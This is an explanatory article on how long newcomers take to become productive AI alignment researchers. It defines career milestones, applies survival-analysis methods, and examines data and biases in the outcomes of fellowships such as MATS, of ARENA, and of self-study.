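# How long newcomers take to become productive AI alignment researchers

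## What counts as productive, and when does the clock start?

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. It is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also deals with misuse and other hazards. Empirical researchers run experiments on existing machine-learning models, while theoretical work consists largely of mathematical reasoning about systems that don't exist yet. The field is young and was recently tiny. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, estimates that in 2022 around 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI.

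How long newcomers take to do useful research matters to the newcomers, who have to choose a way into the field, and to the funders of training programmes. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a forum post that reviews how these programmes judge their own results, estimates that funders have put at least $70 million into them.

Some newcomers are software engineers, some have a background in mathematics or machine learning, and many are young. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, a 2026 post, describes students who drop out of university to do this work and people who have spent ten years getting good at something else. 80,000 Hours thinks a strong software engineer could apply for some research jobs straight away, while other people may need several years of preparation.

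Research contributors carry out research that someone else directs, while research leads choose the questions and direct the work. In empirical teams, contributors need to be very good programmers, whereas leads program less and rely more on "research taste", the ability to tell which questions are worth the effort. The vast majority of leads have a PhD, according to 80,000 Hours, though some people move up from contributor roles without one, and at some large labs the boundary between the two jobs is blurring.

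People reach this work by three main routes. In self-study, a person works through courses and textbooks, reimplements published papers and tries small projects without a supervisor. 80,000 Hours describes this as fairly tough for many people because there is so little structure or mentorship. A research fellowship places newcomers with an experienced mentor for a few months. MATS, a fellowship in alignment, security and governance, pays a stipend and lasts ten weeks in its autumn 2026 round. Pivotal, in London, lasts nine weeks, with up to six more months for strong projects. A PhD programme gives a student a university supervisor and typically takes four to six years.

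### Four milestones

"Productive" has no agreed meaning, so any figure for how long it takes needs a stated milestone. Four are useful.

The first public output is a person's first piece of alignment research that anyone can read, including a forum post or a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review). The first peer-reviewed paper is one that a workshop, conference or journal has accepted after review by other researchers. The first paid safety post is a salaried job in safety research or in the engineering behind it. Stipends do not count, because otherwise every fellow with a stipend would reach this milestone on the first day of the programme. A person reaches independence when they can choose, design and lead research without a supervisor.

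People disagree about which of these counts as productive. *The leaky AI safety pipeline*, a post by an independent researcher who had just had a paper accepted at a workshop, argues that peer review is a reasonable bar because reviewers who know the subject can judge whether a contribution has value, which nobody does reliably for a blog post or a preprint. This is a fair point about quality control, but employers seem to put less weight on papers than it implies. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that working with a candidate directly, or hearing a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague who has, provides much richer evidence than publications do. An engineer who keeps other people's experiments running may also be useful for years without writing a paper of their own.

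Independence is harder to date than the other milestones because it leaves no document behind. Some organisations in the MATS interviews complained that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Any figure for time to independence therefore depends on someone's judgement. Many contributors never want to lead research, so independence isn't a useful test of their productivity.

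The milestones also don't come in a fixed order. A good engineer can get a paid safety job before publishing anything, and a PhD student may have several papers before their first salaried job.

### Where the clock starts

In their tutorial *Survival Analysis Part I*, Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) tell cancer researchers to state what the event is and when observation starts and finishes. Figures on alignment careers often leave out at least one of these.

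Ruth, an invented software engineer, reads about alignment and becomes interested. Ten months later, in month 0, she decides to move into the field. She studies in the evenings until month 8, when she leaves her job to study full-time. She posts some results on a forum in month 10, and a fellowship admits her in month 12. A workshop accepts her paper in month 19, a safety organisation hires her in month 23, and by month 48 she is running projects of her own choosing. The table gives her lags in calendar months.

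| Milestone | From first interest | From decision | From first full-time month | From admission to the fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public output | 20 | 10 | 2 | 2 months before admission |
| First peer-reviewed paper | 29 | 19 | 11 | 7 |
| First paid safety post | 33 | 23 | 15 | 11 |
| Independence | 58 | 48 | 40 | 36 |

Counting from her decision, Ruth took 10 to 48 months to become productive, depending on which of four milestones is used. Her peer-reviewed paper took 29 months or 7, depending only on the starting point.

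Throughout, "lag" means the time from a person's decision to enter alignment research to a stated milestone. First interest is too vague a starting point and may come years before a person acts on it. Admission to a programme has the advantage of a recorded date, but counting from it leaves out the preparation that made admission possible, so programmes look quicker than they are. Some people also have more than one admission date. Clay reviewed 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and found that 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship.

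Some people have passed the milestone before the clock starts. *2022 AI alignment course impact* is BlueDot's follow-up of 342 people who took its online introductory course. BlueDot estimated that 18 of them were already working on AI safety when it accepted them. Their lag from admission to a safety job is negative, so an analyst has to exclude them before calculating how long the others took.

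Some figures are measured from an even later point. BlueDot also advertises that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months of completing a course. That excludes the time spent on the course, and "impactful roles" covers more than research jobs. *The leaky AI safety pipeline* reports eight months from idea to accepted workshop paper, but that covers only one project: about two weeks to check that the idea was possible, four months of building and evaluating, and another four of writing. The researcher had earlier dropped other projects when they became difficult, and the time spent on those should count too.

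Counting calendar months also overstates how much work part-time learners needed. Ruth studied ten hours a week for eight months, which is two full-time months at 40 hours a week. Her forum post therefore took ten calendar months but only four full-time ones. Without this conversion, someone who studies around a job can look slower than a full-time fellow who needed more hours. The same BlueDot course, 25 to 40 hours long, takes one intensive week or several part-time ones.

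Converting part-time hours into full-time months is imprecise. People may learn less from ten hours at the end of working days than from ten hours in the morning, and reviewers don't respond faster to authors who work full-time. Full-time months are better for comparing how much work the routes demand, but calendar months are the right unit for judging whether someone will be ready before a forecast date for transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution).

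### People who have not got there yet

Almost any group of newcomers includes some who have not reached the milestone when the data are collected but may do so later. Statisticians call these censored cases. Leaving them out makes the lag look shorter than it is, because slow people are the most likely to be left out.

Suppose five people enter alignment research. Three publish, after 6, 9 and 14 months. The other two have not published when last observed, at 12 and 18 months. The mean for the three who published is (6 + 9 + 14) / 3 = 9.7 months, but only two of the five had published by then, so it is a poor description of how long entrants take. Treating the other two as if they published when last observed raises the mean to 11.8 months, which is still too low because they will publish after those dates, if at all.

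The Kaplan-Meier method, which Clark and colleagues explain for cancer patients, uses what is known about the two unpublished entrants without inventing dates for them. Let S(t) be the probability that an entrant still has not published t months after starting. S begins at 1 and changes only when somebody publishes. At each such time, the method multiplies the previous value by the share of people still in the running who did not publish:

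S(tⱼ) = S(tⱼ₋₁) × (1 − dⱼ / nⱼ)

Here dⱼ is the number of people who publish at time tⱼ, and nⱼ is the number still unpublished and under observation just before tⱼ.

| Month | What happens | Unpublished and under observation just before | Multiply by | S after this month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | One entrant publishes | 5 | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| 9 | One entrant publishes | 4 | 3/4 | 0.60 |
| 12 | Observation of one entrant ends | 3 | (no change) | 0.60 |
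| 14 | One entrant publishes | 2 | 1/2 | 0.30 |
| 18 | Observation of one entrant ends | 1 | (no change) | 0.30 |

The entrant last seen at month 12 counts in the denominators at months 6 and 9 but not in later ones. The median is the first time at which S is 0.5 or lower. S stays at 0.60 until month 14, when it drops to 0.30, so the median time to publication is 14 months, more than four months longer than the mean for the people who published.

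A median estimated from five people is imprecise. If the entrant last seen at month 12 published in month 13, the group's median is 13. The curve also never reaches zero, so the mean for the whole group can't be calculated from these data. Such studies usually report medians anyway, because times to an event are typically skewed. Clark and colleagues point out that many events happen early and a few happen late, and the late ones would strongly affect a mean.

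MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* analyzes the program's own alumni. Fellows in one cohort had had about two years to publish, and those in a later cohort about six months, so a lower publication rate in the later cohort is weak evidence about the fellows or the training.

Kaplan-Meier estimates assume that people who drop out of view are as likely to publish later as people who stay in view. Alignment careers can easily break this assumption. For example, someone may stop updating an online profile because they have gone back to their old job, and treating them as censored overstates how likely newcomers are to publish.

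Hip-replacement studies face a version of this problem because patients who die cannot need a second operation. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data*, a set of guidelines for joint-replacement studies, warns that Kaplan-Meier estimates overstate the risk of a second operation if the analyst treats deaths as ordinary censoring. The remedy is to treat death as a competing event, one that rules out the event under study, and to estimate the share of all patients who have a second operation by a given time.

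The five entrants illustrate the correction. Suppose the one last seen at month 12 has left the field for good. By month 14, three of the five, or 60%, have published. The Kaplan-Meier figure is 1 − 0.30, or 70%, because the method treats the person who left as having the same prospects as those who stayed. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes a similar case, in which a well-connected newcomer was planning a major life change to work in the field but burned out quickly and moved back towards a more conventional career.

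### Who ends up in the data

Even a careful calculation can mislead if the people in it are unusual. A selection effect is a difference in outcomes caused by who was admitted rather than by what the programme taught. For example, a programme might admit the 20 of its 200 applicants with the most research experience and teach them nothing. Suppose those 20 publish after six months on average, as they would have done anyway, and the other 180 after 14. Comparing the two averages would make it look as if the programme had saved eight months. Real programmes can be even more selective. MATS (2026) made about 120 offers to about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort.

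Following up applicants who narrowly missed a place would remove much of the difference, because they resemble the people who got in. According to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, none of the 17 programmes it covers has published a follow-up of rejected applicants or any other comparison group. Those that discuss what would have happened without the programme rely on asking participants.

Career stories are subject to survivorship bias because the people available to tell them are the ones who succeeded. If 100 people start studying alone, ten become researchers after about a year and 90 give up, an interviewer who talks to the ten will hear that it takes about a year. That is accurate for those ten, but a beginner probably cares more about how likely they are to be among the 90. *How to become an AI safety researcher*, which draws on conversations with eleven people already working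 in the field, is useful for learning what the job involves and what paths exist, but it can't be used to estimate a beginner's chance of success.

Low survey response has a similar effect. Say a fellowship has 100 alumni, of whom 40 have published. If 80% of the published alumni answer a questionnaire and only 20% of the rest do, the organisers get 32 replies from published alumni and 12 from unpublished ones, and they report a publication rate of 73% when the true rate is 40%. MATS warns that its 2025 alumni survey, which was voluntary, leans heavily towards engaged and successful alumni. Surveying early can instead make the reported rate too low, because recent fellows' papers may not be out yet.

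No study found so far follows entrants on all three routes from the start. The closest are BlueDot's follow-up and Clay's data on fellowships. BlueDot found 123 of its 342 participants working roughly full-time on AI safety, a net gain of 105, but the follow-up covers only one course and records where people were at one moment, not how long each took to get there. Clay's data cover nine fellowships but include only alumni who list the fellowship on LinkedIn. Clay says the data could be used to calculate the share still working in AI safety one, two and three years after a fellowship, but that this has not yet been done.

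## How long does it take by self-study?

No published study seems to have measured how long self-study takes. People who study alone don't enrol anywhere, so nobody records when they start or stop. Some of the available advice estimates the hours or weeks needed for particular steps. For a software engineer studying full-time, those estimates add up to 7 to 19 weeks before a first serious research project. At ten hours a week around a job, the same work takes 28 to 78 weeks. The advice is much vaguer about how long it then takes to produce a paper or get a paid post.

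### The steps, in hours

People who can't program have to learn that first. 80,000 Hours doesn't estimate the total time this takes, but it notes that coding bootcamps try to get people with little programming knowledge into well-paid jobs within a couple of months, which is about 350 hours at 40 hours a week. This is probably optimistic, because bootcamps have courses to sell.

The mathematics (mostly calculus and linear algebra, with some statistics) adds less time than people fear. 80,000 Hours considers it much less important than programming and practical machine learning. *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant* is by a software engineer who had three to four years' experience and almost no machine learning. Another version, *Reflections on my 5-month AI alignment upskilling grant*, adds that the engineer had expected to need a full linear algebra course before touching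 PyTorch, the standard library for building neural networks, but was very wrong. The algebra became useful later, and the engineer learned it alongside everything else.

The next step is machine learning, for which there are two estimates. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gives newcomers to mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) at most one month, or about 200 working hours, to learn the basics. He assumes they already know Python and some introductory machine learning. In that month they build a small language model from scratch and learn a few core techniques, such as linear probes, which are simple classifiers that test whether a model's internal activity encodes a given piece of information. Nanda's limit is meant to stop people from reading papers for months before they write any code, so it isn't a measurement of how long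 the basics take to learn.

The other estimate comes from ARENA, a five-week engineering course in London. It spends a week each on neural-network basics, interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) and evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do), and the last week on projects. After the January 2026 course, ARENA asked its 29 participants how long they would have needed to reach the same level alone. Their average answers were 1.6 weeks for the basics, 3.2 for interpretability, 3.0 for reinforcement learning and 1.6 for evaluations. The total is 9.4 weeks, or about 375 hours, for material that ARENA teaches in four weeks.

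These answers are hypothetical, and they come from people who had just rated the course 9.7 out of 10 for enjoyment. They also depend on who was asked. Participants in ARENA's May 2026 course thought the basics alone would have taken them 2.6 weeks, a week longer than the January group. Only four of the 26 had more than a year's experience as software engineers, and many were academics from fields such as neuroscience and particle physics. Neither group started from zero, since ARENA gives applicants a coding test and doesn't consider itself an entry-level programme.

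One participant in the May course said its main benefit was the structure and motivation to get through the material at all, rather than getting through it much faster. Without ARENA, that person might never have finished, a possibility that an average of nine or ten weeks can't account for.

After learning the basics, many people reproduce a published paper by writing the code themselves and checking whether they get the same results. 80,000 Hours quotes a rough test that Google DeepMind's safety team once gave for hiring research engineers. The team would probably want to interview someone who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours and who shared its interests.

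The few hundred hours are the time allowed for one paper, and anyone who can finish in that time already knows how to program and train models, so a beginner needs longer. A learner who spends 375 hours on ARENA's material and then 300 on a paper has spent 675 hours to earn only an interview. Similarly, a hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to immediately interview anyone who could, in a few weeks, add a complex feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. Both tests predate today's coding agents, which can do a lot of this work, so passing them now is probably weaker evidence of a person's ability.

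The last step is a first original project. Nanda recommends starting with two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. After that he recommends sprints of one or two weeks, dropping the project at the end of each sprint unless it looks really promising. He doesn't estimate how long a first result takes. If one sprint in four produced something worth writing up (an invented figure), a learner would need four sprints on average, or four to eight weeks of sprints.

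For theoretical work, 80,000 Hours suggests spending perhaps 10 to 100 hours reading about a topic and another 10 to 100 trying to have new ideas about it. These ranges are wide, which is reasonable given how little is known about how long it takes to come up with a new idea.

### In calendar time

The table converts these figures at 40 hours a week for a full-time learner and 10 for someone with a job, using 200 to 400 hours for "a few hundred hours".

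| Step | Hours | Weeks, full-time | Weeks, with a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, from little knowledge | 350 | 9 | 35 |
| Interpretability basics, at Nanda's limit | 200 | 5 | 20 |
| ARENA's taught material, alone | 375 | 9 | 38 |
| Reproducing one paper | 200–400 | 5–10 | 20–40 |
| Throwaway projects | 80–160 | 2–4 | 8–16 |
| Four research sprints | 160–320 | 4–8 | 16–32 |
| Theory: reading and first ideas | 20–200 | 1–5 | 2–20 |

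Nobody needs to complete every row of the table. An engineer who follows Nanda's advice does the interpretability basics and the throwaway projects, which take 280 to 360 hours, or seven to nine weeks full-time. An engineer who wants firmer foundations might work through ARENA's material and then reproduce a paper, which takes 575 to 775 hours, or 14 to 19 weeks. Someone who can't yet program needs another nine weeks of full-time study for either plan. If they studied in the evenings after work, the more thorough plan would take them about two years, including learning to program.

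Under Nanda's plan, a full-time learner who does four sprints in addition to the other stages could publish a first forum post with some results after 11 to 17 weeks. A peer-reviewed paper takes longer. If it took eight months, as *The leaky AI safety pipeline* did, the learner would have one roughly ten months after starting full-time study, provided they picked the right project the first time, which few people do.

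Nanda's figures cover only preparation for independent research in mechanistic interpretability. He thinks this field is unusually easy to learn alone because it has plenty of teaching material, needs little computing power and gives quick feedback on experiments. His curriculum is often enough preparation for academic groups, but most industry labs expect much stronger engineering skills, which Nanda says take much longer to gain.

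The part-time column assumes that a person studies ten hours a week for many months with nobody expecting anything of them. Taught part-time courses shorten that period. *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* describes the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, a 14-week part-time programme for people who can't leave their jobs, studies or families for a fellowship abroad. At ten hours a week, the programme would take 140 hours, close to the 160 hours in ARENA's four taught weeks at 40 hours each.

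### Is the studying necessary?

*So you want to work on technical AI safety* argues that people overestimate how much they need to study before starting research. It says that spending three to six months only upskilling usually isn't very efficient, unless the person can't program at all. It recommends picking a small open problem and starting immediately as the quicker route. Learners then discover which gaps in their knowledge matter as they work, and they finish with a project to show employers.

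The post recommends first learning to code, then following a walkthrough of one paper's implementation, then implementing another paper without a walkthrough, and finally taking on an open problem that looks like a weekend's work, though it will probably take longer. It tells readers to skip ahead aggressively. Nanda gives similar advice, so two people who do this work agree that long preparation is a mistake.

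*So you want to work on technical AI safety* was written by someone who had a PhD in combinatorics and a couple of years' experience as a software engineer before moving into the field. Someone with that history has already learned how to stay stuck on a problem for weeks, and how to tell a result from a hopeful guess. A newcomer who hasn't may lose more time by starting early, because nobody is there to point out that a project went wrong near the beginning. Nanda warns that feeling sure of a finding doesn't make it true, and that novices tend to become confident in their ideas before they learn to doubt the bad ones. Mentors help a great deal with this, but a solo learner doesn't have one.

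Starting a project early seems right for an engineer who can already train a small model, since the worst outcome is two wasted weeks. It also helps to ask for feedback before committing to anything long, and 80,000 Hours recommends doing so before spending more than about 100 hours reproducing papers.

### Three months or several years

80,000 Hours says some people may need several years to prepare, but it has seen exceptionally talented people move into AI safety from other quantitative fields in less than a year. One of its advisers, who has talked to hundreds of people about these careers, wrote in 2026 that efficient and driven people from many backgrounds can switch within three months.

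These claims are about different milestones, so they don't contradict each other. The three-month figure is for getting into the field in any role. The adviser's plan starts with a couple of dozen hours of reading, enough to hold a sensible half-hour conversation at a conference, then moves on to side projects, networking and applications. The adviser notes that most jobs in the field don't require people to build a transformer (the kind of neural network behind current language models), but that research-heavy roles need more specialised expertise. People without relevant experience may first need to work elsewhere for about a year.

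Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a May 2026 interview that people with no background in AI can get into certain roles in a couple of months. He said this just after describing shortages in operations (hiring, accounting, finding offices), communications and policy. An experienced accountant can do a safety organisation's accounts from the first week, but that experience doesn't teach anyone to design experiments on language models. The three-month figure therefore doesn't apply to research roles.

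"Several years", by contrast, can overstate the time spent on self-study. 80,000 Hours thinks that the best way to become a good machine-learning engineer is to work as one, so for some people those years would include two or three in an ordinary engineering job. They count towards the lag if the person has already decided to enter alignment research, but they are paid and useful, unlike years spent alone with textbooks.

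### Six weeks, in another market

Daniel Ziegler's route to OpenAI is one of the most encouraging stories, but it is old and gives very little evidence of how long a web developer needs. Ziegler left a machine-learning PhD at Stanford, prepared for six weeks for an interview at OpenAI, and got the job. People have often cited his case as the fast alternative to a PhD, which might have taken him six years. But the six weeks covered interview preparation, and Stanford had already admitted him to study machine learning.

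In 2019 Ryan Carey, a safety researcher who also coached people for 80,000 Hours, had similar advice for software engineers. He thought the bar for safety engineers was high, but not insanely high. In his view, someone with a couple of years at Google and an interest in AI had a fair chance of a research engineering job at a top industry lab, and engineers with less prestigious experience had a fair chance at a good academic lab. He also told people not to quit their jobs unless they could easily get another.

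That last piece of advice has held up best. Competition for training places has become severe. ARENA had about 280 applications for its sixth course, about 370 for its seventh and 571 for its eighth, in May 2026. Of those 571 applicants, 27 started the course. After the January 2026 course, ARENA described the job market in technical safety as highly competitive. 80,000 Hours attributes part of the difficulty to a shortage of managers, which more self-study by applicants won't fix. Technical interviews also often test skills that the job doesn't use. *So you want to work on technical AI safety* advises practising standard coding puzzles until a medium-difficulty one takes under half an hour, in addition to everything in the table.

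One person who has made the switch tells newcomers to expect upskilling and job hunting together to take about a year. For a competent engineer, this seems a more sensible figure to plan around than six weeks, though it is one person's impression.

### What happened to the people who tried

According to ARENA's reports, four of the 33 people on its autumn 2024 course had full-time safety roles when it ended, and another 24 were applying or planned to. Eight people had confirmed offers of full-time safety work or study at the end of the fifth course, and four did at the end of the sixth. Six of the 26 people on the May 2026 course had such offers when it ended.

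Hardly any of this can be credited to the training. All six people with jobs in 2026 had their offers before the course began, as did most of the eight on the fifth course. Six others in the May 2026 group were in hiring processes, two of which came about through attending. A more basic problem is that a survey on the last day of a five-week course is too early to find out whether the course led to a job, so these reports can't show how long it takes to get a first paid job.

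Independent study on a grant is closer to the self-taught route. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants for work on catastrophic risks, has paid people to study alignment or try out research for a few months. One was the software engineer with the five-month grant, who then won a place on a two-month research programme in Berkeley run by what is now MATS. The five months exclude any time between deciding to enter the field and starting the grant, and they end with admission to a fellowship rather than a research output. The engineer also paid for tutoring in mathematics and reinforcement learning, and says it sped up the learning quite a bit, so this wasn't purely self-study.

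A success like this proves that someone with that background can do it, but survivorship bias affects grant recipients' accounts too. A list of everyone who received a grant would help. In one rough attempt, someone looked up about 18 recipients of the fund's early-career grants and found at least 14 doing clearly relevant work. The other four were unclear after about 20 minutes of searching, so the share still in the field was between about 78% and 100%.

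That share is high, but "relevant work" included effective altruism and other catastrophic risks as well as AI safety, and the fund had selected these people from its applicants. Nobody recorded when each of them started the work, so a median lag can't be calculated from the 18 cases.

Motivation at the start seems helpful but not essential. Of the 105 people who moved into full-time safety work after BlueDot's 2022 course, 85 already wanted a safety career when they applied, and the other 20 had shown no interest in one.

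There isn't even a list of people who study alone with no grant or course. The hours in the table are therefore best read as the time the work takes someone who finishes it, which is useful for deciding how much money to save before leaving a job.

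## How soon do research fellows publish and find safety work?

Most of the evidence about fellowships comes from MATS. Roughly half of its fellows seem to have a paper around nine months after they start, which for current applicants would be about 14 months after applications close. Few of them were beginners, though, so someone with no research experience would probably take longer. How soon fellows find safety jobs is less clear, because the surveys mix salaried posts with grants, internships and PhD places.

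### How MATS works

MATS has usually run two cohorts a year. Its summer 2025 cohort had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, according to its *Summer 2025* page. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,454 completed applications for that cohort, so about 7% of applicants got in.

For summer 2026, a language model screened out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard and graded the rest. About 600 then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them and largely decided who received an offer.

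Fellows spend the next ten to twelve weeks working full-time on a research project. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and a research manager on MATS's staff helps them plan the work and get unstuck. They write a research plan and present their results at a symposium at the end.

Fellows can then apply for an extension, and MATS decides based on the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the fellow's plan and presentation. Extensions lasted about four months for the 2024 cohorts and have lasted six to 12 months since summer 2025. MATS (2026) estimates that about 75% of fellows continue. A fellow who continues after the initial 12 weeks now spends nine to 15 months at MATS in all.

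MATS fellows do much of their publishable work in the program's extension. When MATS followed up with fellows from its spring 2024 extension, they generally felt that the first ten weeks had let them build momentum but left them far from publishable results. Many said the extension was often the only place where they produced work that outsiders could judge.

### Publication against time

The best data on publication are in a table in MATS's analysis of its alumni, which counts the fellows in each cohort who have at least one publication. MATS may not have published this analysis officially. It is one of 31 generated on 10 May 2026, which are unsigned, don't appear on MATS's website, and read like working notes, with descriptions of software bugs left in. The writer almost certainly worked for MATS, because the analyses draw on application records and mentors' ratings that outsiders wouldn't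 normally see.

The table combines the publication counts with programme dates, which the analysis doesn't include. The dates come from MATS's *ML/AI Safety Research Program* (2023) for cohort 5, its *Program Overview* and call for applications (MATS, 2024) for cohort 7, its next call (MATS, 2025) for cohort 8, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* for cohort 9. The dates for cohort 6, which ran in summer 2024, rest on the assumption that it kept roughly the same weeks as the next summer's cohort. The table pools fellows who stopped after the mentored phase with those who went on to an extension.

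| Cohort | Mentored phase | Months from start to 10 May 2026 | Months from end to 10 May 2026 | Fellows with a publication | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 Jan – 27 Mar 2026 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 12 of 87 | 14% |
| 8 | 16 Jun – 22 Aug 2025 | 10.8 | 8.6 | 57 of 96 | 59% |
| 7 | 6 Jan – 14 Mar 2025 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 56 of 73 | 77% |
| 6 | Mid-Jun – late Aug 2024 (assumed) | About 23 | About 21 | 57 of 75 | 76% |
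| 5 | 8 Jan – 17 Mar 2024 | 28.1 | 25.8 | 33 of 51 | 65% |

The tracker has no publication dates, so the Kaplan-Meier method won't work. It shows each cohort only once, at a different time after the cohort started. If the cohorts are otherwise alike, these five observations give a rough curve of publication against time.

The share of fellows with a recorded publication climbs from 14% at four months to 59% at eleven, reaches about three-quarters at 16 months, and then drops to 65% for the oldest cohort. The share of any one group that has published can't fall over time, so the drop must come from differences between the cohorts or gaps in the records. The standard correction is to pool neighbouring cohorts until the curve stops falling, which here means combining cohorts 5, 6 and 7. Of their 199 fellows, 146 (73%) have published. About a quarter have no recorded publication 16 to 28 months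 after they started, though some of them work on policy or engineering and may never have meant to write papers.

The median falls somewhere between the first two snapshots. A straight line between them crosses 50% at

4.2 + 6.6 × (50 − 13.8) / (59.4 − 13.8) = 9.4 months,

where 6.6 is the number of months between the snapshots. That is about seven months after the mentored phase ends, when most fellows are in their extension.

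The straight line is a guess, since papers tend to bunch around conference deadlines. If most of cohort 8's papers came out in the same few weeks, the median could be as early as five months or as late as ten. The sample is also small. With 96 fellows, cohort 8's 59% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 69%, which alone could put the straight-line median anywhere between about 8.5 and 11 months.

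### Counting from the application

These figures run from the first day of the fellowship, but a newcomer's lag starts earlier. The wait between the application deadline and the start date has grown from two months for cohort 8 (18 April to 16 June) to 4.4 months for the winter 2027 cohort (6 September 2026 to 19 January 2027; MATS, 2026). Adding 4.4 months to the 9.4 months gives a median of about 14 months from the deadline, even for someone who was ready to apply on the day they decided to enter the field.

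Many people don't get into MATS the first time they apply. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that 569 of about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, roughly 26%, had applied before. Someone rejected for that cohort and then admitted for winter 2027 would start a year after their first deadline and reach the median about 21 months after it. Returning applicants do better than first-timers, mostly because more of them get through the early stages of selection.

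### Problems with the tracker

The analysis describes the tracker as having 584 entries, but its rows add up to 382. The missing 202 are unlikely to all be people who had never published, but if they were, the overall share with a publication would fall from 56% to 37%. The analysis assigns anyone who took part more than once to their latest cohort, so the tracker may have had a separate entry for each phase, though this is a guess that the analysis doesn't confirm. The 179 fellows who did an extension would then have two entries each, which would bring the total to 561 and leave only 23 unexplained.

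Assigning people to their latest cohort may also explain why cohort 5's publication share looks so low. MATS had 63 fellows that winter, and 36 people did the extension that followed. The tracker lists only 51 fellows, 25 of them in the extension. Most of the missing people therefore seem to be extension fellows, who publish more than the others. Some of them probably came back for a later cohort. If all 12 missing people had published, cohort 5's share would be 71% and the dip would nearly disappear.

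The analysis also doesn't define a paper. The tracker records papers and citations, which suggests that it leaves out forum posts. The yes-or-no measure seems to count any tracked publication, so it might include a paper that a fellow had nearly finished before the fellowship. One table lists 12 published fellows in cohort 9 and another lists 13. The analysis also counts about six months of publishing time for that cohort, though only about four months had passed since its first day. A count like this is precise enough to show a steep rise over the first year but not to separate a median of eight months from one of ten.

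In the tracker, 78% of cohort 8 fellows did an extension, compared with 49% of cohort 5 fellows. Cohort 8's extensions were also longer, and some were probably still running in May 2026. If longer extensions let fellows attempt bigger projects, later cohorts could publish more slowly at first and then catch up.

Across cohorts 5 to 8, 75% of fellows who did an extension have a publication, compared with 59% of those who didn't. The extension may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups differed before it began. MATS gives extensions to fellows whose mentors endorse them, and for the spring 2024 extension, fellows also had to secure outside funding.

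At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, mentors judged that 77% of the 56 fellows they evaluated could get a first-author paper into a top conference within a year. Two years later, only 65% of that cohort had a publication of any kind in the tracker. Mentors were judging what fellows could do, not predicting what they would do, and the tracker is missing some people. Even so, a mentor's forecast probably isn't a safe basis for planning.

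### What fellows report in surveys

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of the 72 people who replied, 68% had published alignment research during or since the fellowship. This is a looser milestone than the tracker's, because the most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research appears. Respondents had also finished the fellowship anywhere from about half a year to more than two years earlier, so the 68% isn't a publication rate for any fixed number of months.

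Only 46% of an estimated 157 alumni replied. The share of all alumni who had published could therefore be anywhere from 31%, if no non-respondents had published, to 85%, if all of them had. It is probably below the 68% found among respondents, since people with something to report are more likely to answer.

MATS contacted fellows from the spring 2024 extension about five months after it ended in July 2024 and about 11 months after their fellowship had started, and 18 replied. Around 75% of extension fellows had published in some form, including blog posts and code. MATS is inconsistent about how many had peer-reviewed publications. Its summary puts the share at 57% of those who had published, which would be about 43% of the whole cohort, but later in the same report it is 57% of the whole cohort.

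That 75% is reasonably consistent with the tracker, which lists a publication for 59% of cohort 8 at about the same point. The tracker's figure is lower, but it includes people who skipped the extension and probably doesn't count blog posts.

The most recent survey, from the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies, and MATS's analysis covers 106 of them. In cohort 7, 22 of the 30 respondents (73%) had published six to nine months after starting. This would put the median time to publication below nine months if respondents were representative, but the survey was voluntary and leans towards successful alumni. Seven to ten months later, the tracker listed 77% of the whole cohort as published, so either hardly anyone published in between or the respondents were ahead of the rest. The second explanation seems much more likely.

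Some of the survey's figures can't measure what a fellowship produced. Six of the 33 respondents from cohort 8 reported a paper at a top conference, although their fellowship began in June 2025 and the survey closed by the end of September. Conferences take months to review papers, so these papers almost certainly either predate the fellowship or came from people who had already been through an earlier cohort.

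### Finding safety work

MATS advertises that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, in a notice it sent to an academic mailing list to recruit for summer 2026. The notice gives no measurement date, and "working in AI safety" covers much more than salaried jobs. In the 2024 alumni survey, 78% of respondents did alignment work of some kind, including 29% who described it as independent research and 49% who worked for someone else, some of them as interns.

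Five months after the spring 2024 MATS extension ended, 61% of the 18 respondents worked full-time on AI safety, but few had jobs at established organisations. A third of the 18 were doing independent research, and 22% were pursuing PhDs. By one of MATS's counts, 6% worked at a technical safety organisation, and by another, about 17% had found work at established organisations. So between one and three of the 18 had a salaried job at such an organisation about 11 months after their fellowship started, and one more had co-founded a new one.

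Three respondents (17%) had no paid position. MATS calls this a partial failure of its support for people leaving the programme, and attributes some of the difficulty to a shortage of posts. Most fellows had aimed for a frontier lab, a company that builds the most capable AI models, but MATS couldn't identify a clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and succeeded. One respondent got a technical job at a frontier lab, but not in safety. With a sample of 18, these percentages could easily be off by 15 or 20 points, but the evidence suggests that a publication usually comes before a salaried safety job.

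The 2024 alumni survey is a little more encouraging. In it, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. If the others did equally well, about a third of respondents had accepted a job. MATS didn't ask when they accepted, so the survey doesn't show how long it took them to find a job.

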